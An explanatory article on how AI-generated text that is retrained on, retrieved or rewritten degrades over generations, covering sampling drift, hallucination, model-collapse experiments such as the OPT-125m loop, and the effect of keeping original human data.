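# Slow cumulative harms from recycled AI-generated text

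## How machine-written text comes to be reused

A large language model is a program that produces text after training on a very large collection of text. People use these programs to draft articles, translate web pages, condense reports and answer questions, and much of the output ends up online, usually without a label identifying it as machine-written. Search engines index it, other writers borrow from it, and companies that build language models collect it to train new ones. *Recycled text* is text produced by a language model that the same model or another one later copies, rewrites, summarises, retrieves or learns from.

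A single rewrite may change very little, perhaps dropping a date or turning a "possibly" into a plain statement. Such errors would matter less if someone always checked the original. When each version is based only on the one before it, lost details are not restored, and small losses can add up over years without any noticeable event. How bad this gets depends heavily on how much of the older material people keep and on who checks the new material.

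### Learning from text and sampling from it

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

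A language model amounts to a probability distribution over texts. A training program runs through the collected text block by block and adjusts the model's billions of parameters so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Nothing in this procedure refers to the world outside the text, so high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ (2026) puts it in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

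The program writes by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per candidate token. Each piece is as long as its token's probability, so most darts land on the long pieces.

The *tail* of the distribution consists of seldom-mentioned facts, minority views and unusual wordings. A finite sample often misses them. If a word makes up a share p of a text and a model writes M words, the chance that the word never appears is (1 − p)^M. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) starts from this formula. In an output of 100,000 words, the chance is about 37% for a word with a share of one in 100,000 and practically zero for a word with a share of one in a thousand. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) gives the simpler example of a fair die rolled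 ten times. There is roughly one chance in six that no 2 comes up, and if that happens, a die rebuilt to match the rolls can never show a 2.

Riis shows that sampling leaves a word's expected share unchanged from one *generation* (one full turn of the loop) to the next, because samples that overrepresent a rare word offset those that underrepresent it. A later sample can reverse a gain, but if each new sample replaces the old text, a word missing from one sample never returns. Population geneticists call the same process drift, in which a rare gene variant dies out of a small population through chance alone. Riis's proofs concern simple models that count word sequences and give unseen words a probability of zero. A modern neural model gives every token some probability, so its tail of rare words thins gradually.

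Aboulalaâ estimates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Chatbot operators therefore trim this tail of unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, commonly 0.9 to 0.95. A low *temperature* makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less so. These methods improve individual answers, but they also systematically give the output a shorter tail than the model's own distribution. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that such output may become the next training set.

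When a fact is rare in the training text, a model may state it wrongly, which is worse than leaving it out. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so a model that saw it only once in training has little to go on, but it will still produce a plausible date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any later tuning. The paper argues that later tuning doesn't remove the habit of guessing because most tests award a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

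Newer models store far more rare facts than older ones did. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of them when given the passage that originally preceded the fact. The models did less well on plain questions. Of the facts it had stored, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of those from the most-visited fifth of pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited fifth. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered cut that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. For recycling, what a model writes matters more than what it has stored, because later readers, whether people or models, receive only the text.

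### Three routes of reuse

An invented example makes the routes easier to follow. Suppose a local-history website carries this paragraph, and no other page covers the event:

> On the night of 3 March 1874 fire destroyed the grain store at Vellmark. The harbour register lists eleven dead, but Anton Reuss, the priest who buried them, wrote of fourteen. The fire may have started in a cooper's workshop. The *Vellmark Courier* quoted a boatman who said the alarm bell "rang an hour late".

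One way machine-written text gets reused is as training data. A developer trains a model on web pages, people publish what the model writes, and the developer's next collection includes those pages. Xie and Hu express the mixture at round t as (1 − λ) parts human text and λ parts model output, and the danger rises with λ. *Model collapse* is the usual name for the degradation of models that train over generations on model output. Much of this reuse is deliberate, and it can work well. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that many leading laboratories now generate training data with their own models, and describes a synthetic corpus, built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, that produced models competitive with others of their size. That corpus stays close to known human passages, whereas a general web crawl collects text of unknown origin.

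A model trained on the Vellmark page and billions of others might later answer that eleven people died, and leave out the priest. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, measured omissions of this sort with 1,094 questions about obscure facts that have more than one documented answer, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best of 32 models gave every documented answer to 52.4% of the questions and only one answer to nearly all the others. Answers were more complete where more documents supported the less common account. If someone publishes the model's answer about Vellmark, the next collection of web pages will have two pages that say eleven died and only one that also mentions fourteen, so the imbalance will have grown. The model might also get the year wrong, for the reason that Kalai and colleagues give. In either case, the history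 website is no longer visible as the source. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) argues that this follows from how the technology works, since a model has to dissolve its separate sources before it can generate anything.

Retrieval lets a model reuse text without new training. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search tool fetches documents and gives them to the model, which uses them to answer and can cite them. This partly restores the link to sources. If a user asks about Vellmark, a search assistant could find the website, reply that a fire in 1874 killed eleven people, and add a link. A travel blogger then has a model expand that reply into an article. Druck and Smith built their simulations around the same step. They took a model's answer, removed the citation marks, had the model turn it into an online article, and added the article to the documents for the next round. When another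 user asks about Vellmark, the search may return the blog. The new answer still has a citation, but it leads to a copy, and a reader who finds both pages will count two sources for the figure of eleven when there is only one.

When an AI assistant searches the web, it bases its answer on a handful of documents, so a new page can affect answers as soon as the search tool finds it. In training, that page is diluted among billions. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the cited pages they could read, a detection program flagged about 16% as AI-generated. Their audit does not establish that those pages were wrong, or that any assistant was retrieving its own earlier answers.

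In direct rewriting, the text itself goes through a model again. Someone translates the Vellmark paragraph, someone else condenses the translation for a list of historic fires, and a third person has the list simplified for schoolchildren. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) followed texts through chains of machine translation and found that the distortion depended on the languages used and often grew when a chain included more languages or models. Rewriting can also remove expressions of doubt. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) gives an example from medical reports, where "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present" over repeated paraphrases. The tentative claim about the cooper's workshop could become a statement of fact in the same way.

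When one model passed a story to the next in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), quotes and hedges disappeared quickly, while the place, the organisation and the central figures survived. After 100 steps, the experimenters asked for a version addressed to a human reader, but this restored almost nothing, with the average number of surviving story elements moving from 8.7 to 8.8. After such a chain, the Vellmark paragraph might read: "In 1874 a fire that began in a cooper's workshop destroyed the Vellmark grain store and killed eleven people." This version reads well and gives a reader no reason to look further.

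Outside the laboratory, these routes overlap. A machine-translated page can appear in search results and influence an AI-generated answer, which someone then turns into an article. Both the page and the article can end up in a training set.

### Four kinds of damage

The shortened sentence about Vellmark has lost *rare content*, the priest's count of fourteen, and gained *false content*, because it states a guess about the cause as a fact. It has also lost its *provenance*, the record of where a text came from and what people or programs did to it. It no longer mentions the register, the priest or the newspaper, so a reader who doubted the figure of eleven would not know where to check. The remaining kind of damage, *reduced variety*, shows only when many texts are compared, for example if a hundred pages about the fire gave the same facts in the same order in nearly the same words.

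Accuracy, variety and sourcing can change independently. The sentence "A fire at Vellmark in 1874 killed at least eleven people" is accurate on either count of the dead but has no source, while a false sentence can link correctly to the blog it came from. If a hundred pages that disagreed about the year are all changed to give the right one, accuracy rises and variety falls.

Loss of provenance is the easiest to overlook because the claim itself survives. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) discusses it in the memory systems that carry a chatbot's notes from one conversation to another. These systems have to shorten what they store, and hedges, attributions and dates look like padding. The paper borrows the term "factwashing" for a rewrite that keeps a claim but removes what made it checkable. It cites earlier work by Kwon in which 55% of notes drawn from conversational hearsay lost any sign of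 how well founded the claim was, compared with 7% of notes drawn from business email.

A task that prevents one kind of damage may do little to prevent another. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) compared model-written summaries of real events with model-written stories about the same events. The summaries were safer in one respect, since they never reversed the roles of the people involved, but they obscured attribution and dropped content more often than the stories did.

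*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that recycling can worsen one kind of damage while reducing another. In its experiment, four language models wrote short news-style articles about twelve factual matters over five rounds, using material in which false accounts outnumbered correct ones by three to one. From the third round on, some writers also received two articles from the previous round, while others received outside material of the same length. By the last round, recycling had raised the share of articles that contained the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points and lowered the share that endorsed it by 8.33 points. The writers had become more cautious, reporting the error as something that others said, but they still kept every detail of it available for the next writer. A checker who counted only endorsements would have recorded an improvement.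 The effects differed between models and between facts, and the steady supply of false accounts was harsher than most topics would meet, so the sizes of these changes are a poor guide to the web at large. Their opposite directions are still reason enough to measure the presence of a false claim separately from its endorsement.

Reuse does not have to do harm. Riis also models the effect of filtering text before publication. If the filter passes whatever is typical, the body of text grows shallower, but if it rewards correctness, quality or novelty, richer structure can persist indefinitely. An editor who checks the Vellmark summary against the harbour register is filtering for correctness.

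### Recycling and disinformation

Disinformation is falsehood that somebody intends others to believe, and nobody in the Vellmark chain intended that. The blogger wanted an article, the translator a readable page, and the teacher a text that children could follow, and each of them got it. Xie and Hu make a similar distinction for training data between *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants material to make a model misbehave, and model collapse, which generally comes from drift that no one planned.

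Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that publish AI-written "best of" lists ranking their own brand first, in the hope that search assistants will repeat them. Once such a list is online, people and programs with no stake in the brand can spread it. Liu's writers likewise had no stake in the false claims they passed on. They were asked only to write a short article for a general audience, and the claims were in the material they were given.

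The difference affects how anyone would find the problem. An investigator of disinformation can look for a motive, a paymaster or a network of accounts acting together, but recycling has none of these. A fact-checker who tested the claim that at least eleven people died at Vellmark would correctly find it true, even though the priest's count and the harbour register were already gone.

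## A language model retrained on its own output

The harshest test of recycled training data is to train a model, have it write a new training set, train the next model only on that set, and repeat. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Curse of Recursion*, the preprint that introduced the term "model collapse". An earlier version used "model dementia", which they dropped after readers objected that it trivialised the illness. The new name echoes "mode collapse", a known fault in which image generators end up producing the same few pictures. A revised version of the preprint appeared in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024).

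### The experiment

The experimenters used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They cut wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into blocks of 64 tokens and fine-tuned the model on them, continuing its earlier training rather than starting from scratch. For each block, the tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens. These continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original, and the experimenters trained the next generation on it. They ran the procedure five times with different random seeds, each time for nine generations after the first model.

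Fine-tuning keeps each model close to its starting point, so training from scratch on the same synthetic text might have done more damage. Shumailov and colleagues decided against that experiment because of its carbon emissions. On the other hand, their model had 125 million parameters, which was tiny even in 2023, and a small model makes more mistakes for its successor to learn.

The models generated their text by *beam search*. At each step, the program keeps the five most probable partial continuations and extends all of them, and at the end it outputs the one with the highest total probability. Standard beam search makes no random draws and picks something close to the most typical text for each prompt, so the output is narrower than the model's own distribution, however well the model has learned.

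The experimenters scored each generation by its *perplexity* on real wikitext2 test articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens it is

P(w₁, …, w_T)^(−1/T)

and a value of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before any tuning and 34 after tuning on the real articles. Later generations, which trained only on generated text, lost 20 to 28 points. *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts generation 9 at 53. That is much worse than 34 but still far better than 115, so even the ninth model had learned a good deal about Wikipedia prose from machine-written text.

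In a second setting, every new training set included a random 10% of the original data, and the decline was minor, with generation 9 scoring 37. These models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the difference between the settings may not be due only to the original data. Both settings replace nearly all the human text at every generation, and the DeepLearning.AI summary describes the procedure as a worst case.

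The models' output changed in a way that average perplexity does not show. Shumailov and colleagues scored each generation's output with the first model, which was tuned on real articles. Over the generations, more of the output consisted of sequences to which that model gave high probability, while a small part shifted toward sequences it would almost never have written. The output was losing rare features of human writing, and the new improbable sequences were errors.

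One prompt was about the design of English parish church towers in the Perpendicular style. Generation 0's output already contradicted itself, placing a church in the 18th century and then dating it to the late 19th. Generation 1 mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Small models often repeat themselves like this, and repetition alone might have caused the decline. To test this, the experimenters penalized repeated phrases. Perplexity doubled, because the penalty pushed the models into unlikely wordings that their successors then learned. Repetition is therefore unlikely to have caused the decline, but beam search still might have.

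### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error that compound over generations. They regard *finite sampling* as the main one. A limited sample can miss possible outcomes, just as ten rolls of a die may not include a 2. This error would disappear if the sample were infinite.

*Limited expressiveness* means that the model's form prevents it from matching the data, however much data there is. A single bell curve fitted to data with two well-separated humps peaks in the valley between them, so many of its samples fall where there was almost no data. On its own, this error occurs only once, because another bell curve can match those samples perfectly.

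*Imperfect learning* covers faults in the training procedure, such as a biased algorithm or a poorly chosen quantity to optimise. These faults would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. The 2023 preprint listed only sampling and expressiveness errors. Neither version lists the decoding method as a separate source of error, although beam search would shift the output even if all three errors were zero.

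The authors also distinguish two stages of model collapse. In *early* model collapse, a model starts to lose information about the tail of the distribution. In *late* model collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The evidence for the late stage comes mostly from simpler systems. In the 2023 preprint, an image model that had learned handwritten digits was drawing blends of all the digits by generation 20. A pair of bell curves, refitted 2,000 times with a thousand samples each time, shrank almost to a point. For fine-tuned language models, the preprint reported "only early signs".

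### How rare items drop out

Finite sampling is the easiest of these errors to follow mathematically. Riis starts from the probability that M independent draws all miss an item of probability q, which is (1 − q)^M, or close to e^(−qM) when q is small. A generation of 1,000 draws therefore has about a 37% chance of missing an item of probability 0.001 and about a 0.7% chance of missing an item of probability 0.005.

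Even the more common item can disappear, because the risk recurs each time the model is retrained. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how this risk builds up when each generation learns only from the last. One way to picture their result is to treat every copy of an item as the start of a family line. Each copy leaves an average of one copy in the next sample, but it may leave none or several. The line has a 37% chance of dying out by the first generation, 53% by the second and 84% by the tenth. An item of probability 0.005 starts with about five copies in a sample of a thousand, and it vanishes only when all five lines have ended. The chance of that within ten generations is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. For an item that starts with 20 copies, it is about 3%.

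The number of generations an item lasts grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original data. Suresh and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because relatively frequent words and phrases could survive a very large number of retrainings. A fact that appears only twice would tend to disappear much sooner.

If such a loop never stops, one item ends up with all the probability. An item's expected share stays at its starting value, q, but its actual share must end at either 0 or 1. The item therefore ends up with all the probability with chance q and disappears with chance 1 − q.

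Real language models do not treat words as independent draws, and the rarest features do not always disappear first. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) measured how quickly different linguistic features decayed when models trained on their own output. A feature's structural depth significantly predicted its decay rate, but its frequency did not. Surface markers became more common while deep syntactic structures died away, a loss that a count of rare words could miss entirely.

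### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Variety can also shrink in a quantity such as sentence length, where there are no separate items to lose. We assume that the quantity follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², which measures the spread. We then draw n values, estimate the mean and variance from them, draw n new values from the estimated curve, and repeat the process.

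The usual unbiased estimate of the variance divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1. It is right on average, so the expected variance stays at σ² in every generation, but the variance still tends to zero in almost every run.

Both statements hold because the errors multiply. Each generation changes the variance by a random factor:

σ²ₖ₊₁ = σ²ₖ × χ²ₙ₋₁ / (n − 1)

Here χ²ₙ₋₁ stands for the sum of n − 1 squared draws from a standard bell curve. The factor averages exactly 1, but in a product a fall outweighs an equal rise. If a factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, its average is 1, and yet one of each leaves only 0.75 of the starting value. The long-run trend of a product depends on the average logarithm of its factors, which here is about −1/(n − 1). After k generations, the variance in a typical run is therefore about

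σ² × e^(−k/(n − 1))

With 100 samples per generation, roughly 36% of the original variance remains after 100 generations. Individual runs differ widely, and about a quarter of them have more variance by then than they started with. After 1,000 generations, only about 1% do, and the typical run has kept less than a ten-thousandth of its variance. The average stays higher than that because a shrinking minority of runs have enormous variance.

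The centre of the curve also drifts, so each run narrows around a value that is usually wrong. After 100 generations of 100 samples each, the centre's root-mean-square distance from μ equals one original standard deviation. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, even if the original data don't follow a bell curve, the fitted variance goes to zero with probability 1 when the sample size is fixed, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

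How long this takes depends on n. Suresh and colleagues show that the chance of the standard deviation still exceeding a threshold ε after k generations is at most

(σ₀/ε) × e^(−k/(4n − 1))

where σ₀ is the standard deviation at the start. With a million samples per generation, the collapse of a bell curve takes on the order of a million generations. The wikitext2 loop generated tens of thousands of blocks each time and lost 20 or more perplexity points within nine generations. Finite sampling can remove individual rare items that fast, but it probably can't account for so large a drop in average performance. Imperfect learning and beam search are likelier causes.

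### A fault in the sampler

A later paper, *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026), shows how much the writing software can matter. Liu and Han ran self-training loops on eight models of one to four billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 short openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on those. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were distinct.

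For StableLM-2-1.6B, that share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. It ended at 0.95 instead when the experimenters changed the line of code that set the *seed*, the number from which a program generates its random draws. With one fixed seed, the software used the same random draws for every text in a batch, so it tended to pick the same words at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training then made those words more probable. The next generation used the same draws, which favoured those words again by a wider margin. Liu and Han compare this with soldiers whose marching in step brought down a suspension bridge near Manchester in 1831.

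Seven of the eight models lost most of their variety when their texts shared a seed, but all seven stayed at 0.98 or above when each text had its own. After three generations with a shared seed, the StableLM model was switched to separate seeds. Most of its variety came back, but 46% of its texts still began with the same phrase.

The finding casts doubt on some reports of rapid collapse. Liu and Han examined the published data from a peer-reviewed study that retrained a much larger model, Gemma-2-27B. The study's code set one random seed for a whole batch. In one iteration, three quarters of the released rows were repeated nearly as often as expected from this fault. The fault doesn't explain the decline of OPT-125m, since standard beam search has no random draws to repeat.

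Separate seeds did not make the loop harmless either. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, much as the theory of accumulating errors predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations, but their variety scores stayed high because incoherent text can be very varied. *SIGMA* (2026) also found slow change in a loop that restarted from the same base model every time. Its measure of output spread shrank mildly but consistently over 50 generations.

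### Fluent answers, wrong facts

Perplexity and variety both describe the wording of a text. A model could keep writing fluent encyclopedic prose while getting facts wrong, and most early experiments would not have detected this. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, therefore tracked factual accuracy separately. They retrained Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, on 64-token blocks from the same Wikipedia collection, making 25%, 50% or 100% of the text synthetic. At each generation they tested the model on 500 questions about history, geography, religion and general facts from the exam benchmark MMLU.

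The researchers describe three stages in a model retrained on its own output. Its answers are accurate at first. Accuracy then falls while the model still answers in the right format and assigns its answers high probability, which they call being "confidently wrong". Finally, the output breaks down and accuracy approaches the 25% expected from guessing. The middle stage began late when a quarter of the training text was synthetic and early when all of it was, and in the second case the breakdown followed.

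One question, based on a passage about Hernán Cortés, was about Spanish motives in the Americas. In the run with 25% synthetic text, the original model chose the right answer, the expansion of Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. At generation 6, the model chose "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936 and added that the text explicitly stated this, so a reader without the passage would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

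Perplexity on the models' own output was a poor measure of the damage. In the fully synthetic run, it stayed steady between generations 5 and 10, although perplexity on real articles had risen sharply.

The size of the effect is hard to trust because the published results are sometimes inconsistent. Generation 0 is the same untouched model in every run, but a table of sample answers shows it answering the Cortés question correctly in two runs and wrongly in the third. The paper also gives a mean accuracy of 0.72 for one style of prompt, but the scale on the matching chart stops at about 0.35. Keisha and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small model and five subjects.

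Their accuracy score also mixes knowledge with the ability to follow a format. When half the training text was synthetic, accuracy on US history questions collapsed by generation 6 with prompts that included worked examples, but not until about generation 8 with short-answer prompts. Both kinds of prompt required the same facts, so part of the measured loss must have come from difficulty following the prompt format.

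*ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a test that avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to answer anything. The tester gives the model a short context and two possible next sentences, one true and one false, and checks which one the model assigns the higher probability. In one item, about a 1988 album by the metal band Slayer, the true sentence calls the album the band's second collaboration with the producer Rick Rubin, and the false one calls it the first. Both are equally fluent, so a general decline in style should affect them about equally.

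Keisha and colleagues also tried to slow the loss by restricting the training text to passages about world religions. Accuracy on the religion questions fell about 15 times more slowly than with general text. They chose the passages to match the exam, so this result is not evidence that knowledge of other subjects would last longer.

### Larger models

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) report the clearest repeat at a larger scale in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family whose original training data are public. In each of three rounds, each model generated a billion tokens and then continued its general training on them. The table shows the results for text the models wrote without a human-written opening. Natural Questions tests factual recall with questions people typed into a search engine,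 and the average covers six benchmarks.

| Model | Measure | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Perplexity on original training text | 11.04 | 11.84 |
| 7 billion | Natural Questions | 29.0 | 26.0 |
| 7 billion | MMLU | 59.8 | 59.4 |
| 7 billion | Average score | 59.9 | 58.6 |
| 13 billion | Perplexity on original training text | 9.61 | 10.24 |
| 13 billion | Natural Questions | 34.5 | 33.0 |
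| 13 billion | MMLU | 63.4 | 61.9 |
| 13 billion | Average score | 65.3 | 63.6 |

These declines are small compared with those of OPT-125m. The smaller model's largest drop was in factual recall, by about a tenth of its starting score, while its MMLU score barely changed. The larger model's pattern differed, with its largest drop in reading comprehension. Three rounds are too few to show whether the decline would level off or speed up, and a billion tokens is very little compared with what these models were originally trained on.

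When Nakamura and colleagues ran one round with a billion tokens from the developers' own second-stage training corpus, the average score rose to 60.6 for the smaller model and stayed at 65.3 for the larger, so extra training alone did not cause the collapse. Filtering the synthetic text by perplexity brought no improvement over the original model. Differences in the text's variety did not track the scores either, which counts against any account that blames collapse on lost variety alone. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the synthetic text's low quality was the cause. When GPT-4o compared samples of the smaller model's text with samples from the original corpus, it preferred the original in 86% of cases after the first round and 98% after the third.

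Other laboratories have reported that models improve when they train on their own output. Nakamura and colleagues argue that those gains come from what people add to the training process, such as carefully designed prompts and quality checks. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues reached a compatible result using a shared testing framework in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*. Accuracy dropped consistently over repeated rounds of continued training when most of the text was synthetic, and realistic curation only partly reduced the damage.

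It is unclear whether even larger models would resist the damage better. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied the question in a simplified mathematical setting and found that larger models can amplify the damage. Their theory indicates that past a certain size, which can be extremely large for very large datasets, further growth may reduce the damage but not eliminate it. The OLMo-2 results don't settle the question, because the 13-billion-parameter model lost slightly more on average than the smaller one, but its perplexity worsened less.

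Training on synthetic text once differs from doing so in a loop. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained models from scratch and found that one round with synthetic text need not harm performance, at least when the text rephrased existing documents and was mixed with natural text. Textbook-style synthetic text did produce patterns like those of model collapse. A rephrased document still draws on a human source, whereas the later generations of OPT-125m had little human text to draw on beyond their prompts. Human text can also stay in the training set, and in *Collapse or Thrive* models remained stable when new output was added to the earlier data instead of replacing it.

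## Retraining when the original human data are kept

The OPT-125m loop discarded all or nearly all of the human text after the first generation. Developers don't normally do this. Old web pages stay online after a company trains a model. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) found from published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families that developers reuse some earlier training data and add newly collected web text.

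Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested two ways of repeatedly training models on generated text. Under *replace*, each model trains only on the output of the model before it. Under *accumulate*, each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model. Neither version adds new human text, so even *accumulate* is harsher than reality in that respect.

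### Stories, molecules and faces

The language experiment used TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that totals about 470 million tokens. The "real" data were therefore also synthetic. They still work for the comparison, which needs only a fixed starting point, but such uniform stories probably contain far fewer rare words and patterns than human writing, so retraining had fewer to remove.

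The experimenters trained small models from scratch, with one pass over the data. Each model generated a new collection of stories as large as TinyStories, and the next model was trained either on that collection alone or on TinyStories plus every collection generated so far. The table gives perplexity on original stories held back from training, converted from the published losses. Generation 1 is the model trained only on TinyStories.

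| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, writing at temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | about 340 | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 125 million parameters | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | not tested |

Sampling at a low temperature makes unlikely words rarer in the generated text, so the next model has less chance to learn them. This severely degraded the models within a few generations when each generation's text replaced the previous training data, but it had almost no effect on perplexity if the earlier stories stayed in the training set.

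The models trained on accumulated text even improved slightly, probably because they had more text and took more training steps than the first model. To check whether quantity also explained the gap between the two methods, Gerstgrasser and colleagues did some of the replacement runs with synthetic collections that grew as fast as the accumulated ones. The small GPT-2 model's perplexity still rose to 8.8 by generation 4, so keeping the earlier text mattered for reasons other than quantity.

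The researchers repeated the comparison with a program that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. When synthetic shapes replaced the earlier data, the program's error jumped as soon as it trained on them and then changed little. The error stayed roughly constant over eight generations when synthetic shapes were added to the earlier data instead.

Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. A model trained only on its predecessor's pictures eventually generated essentially one face. The accumulating model still generated both men and women, but its error rose slowly, and details such as glasses and accessories became rare in the new faces. It could still accurately reproduce photographs of people with glasses or hats, so it had kept the ability to represent these details. But only the new faces are added to the next training set.

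Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated all the synthetic text in these experiments by random sampling. They left deterministic generation for later work, so they did not test accumulation with methods like the beam search used in the OPT-125m loop.

### Why the old data limit the error

The mathematics is simplest for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to noisy data. We fit a line to real points, use it to generate new points with fresh noise, fit another line, and repeat. Let ŵₙ be the slope we estimate in generation n, and let eₙ be the error that the new noise would cause in a line fitted to the new points alone.

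Under replacement, each estimate equals the previous one plus a new error:

ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ

Without the original data to correct it, the estimate drifts at random. If the first model has an expected squared error of V, each later generation adds another V, so generation n has an expected squared error of n × V.

Under accumulation, generation n has n equally large batches of points. The first n − 1 batches together give the old estimate, ŵₙ₋₁. The newest batch gives ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Averaging them in proportion to their size gives

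ŵₙ = [(n − 1) ŵₙ₋₁ + (ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ)] / n = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

The new error counts for only 1/n, and its square for 1/n². The total is therefore

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds V × π²/6, or about 1.64 V. For T points per generation, d input variables and noise of variance σ², V equals σ²d/(T − d − 1).

Gerstgrasser and colleagues count the model fitted to real data as generation 1, so the tenth model comes after nine synthetic batches. Its error is 10 times the first model's if each batch replaces the earlier data, and about 1.55 times if each batch is added to the earlier data. The middle column below shows the case where purely synthetic data replace the old data but grow to the same total size as the accumulated data.

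| Generation | Replace | Replace, with growing synthetic data | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

Real points make up only a hundredth of the data by generation 100, yet the error has almost stopped growing. Every model after the first in the last column is still worse than the first. If a developer refitted the line to only the original points, the error would stay at 1. The theorem bounds the harm from synthetic data in this setting but doesn't show any benefit from adding such data.

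### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Whether a permanent 64% increase in error counts as collapse depends on the definition. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions across 28 papers on the subject and applies each to the regression example.

| What counts as collapse | Accumulate | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Error rises catastrophically | no | yes |
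| 2. Error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | yes | yes |
| 3. Error grows without limit | no | yes |
| 4. Variety shrinks toward zero | no | no |
| 5. The relationship between the amount of data and performance changes | yes | yes |
| 6. Distinct groups in the data vanish or blend together | no | no |
| 7. The tail disappears | no | no |
| 8. The model produces things that the real data would not contain | no | no |

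When data accumulate, the error rises to 1.64 times its starting value and levels off. This counts as collapse under the second definition, which requires only that the error rise, but not under the third, which requires it to grow without limit.

Researchers have also disagreed about real experiments. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on photographs of faces plus its own output, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They concluded that keeping the photographs only delays an inevitable decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that keeping them avoids collapse.

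A single paper can also switch between definitions. What Shumailov and colleagues call early and late collapse correspond to definitions 7 and 6 respectively, but their theorem about the refitted bell curve falls under definition 3. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance in that theorem grows without limit only because the centre of the curve wanders. The vanishing tail adds only a limited amount to the distance.

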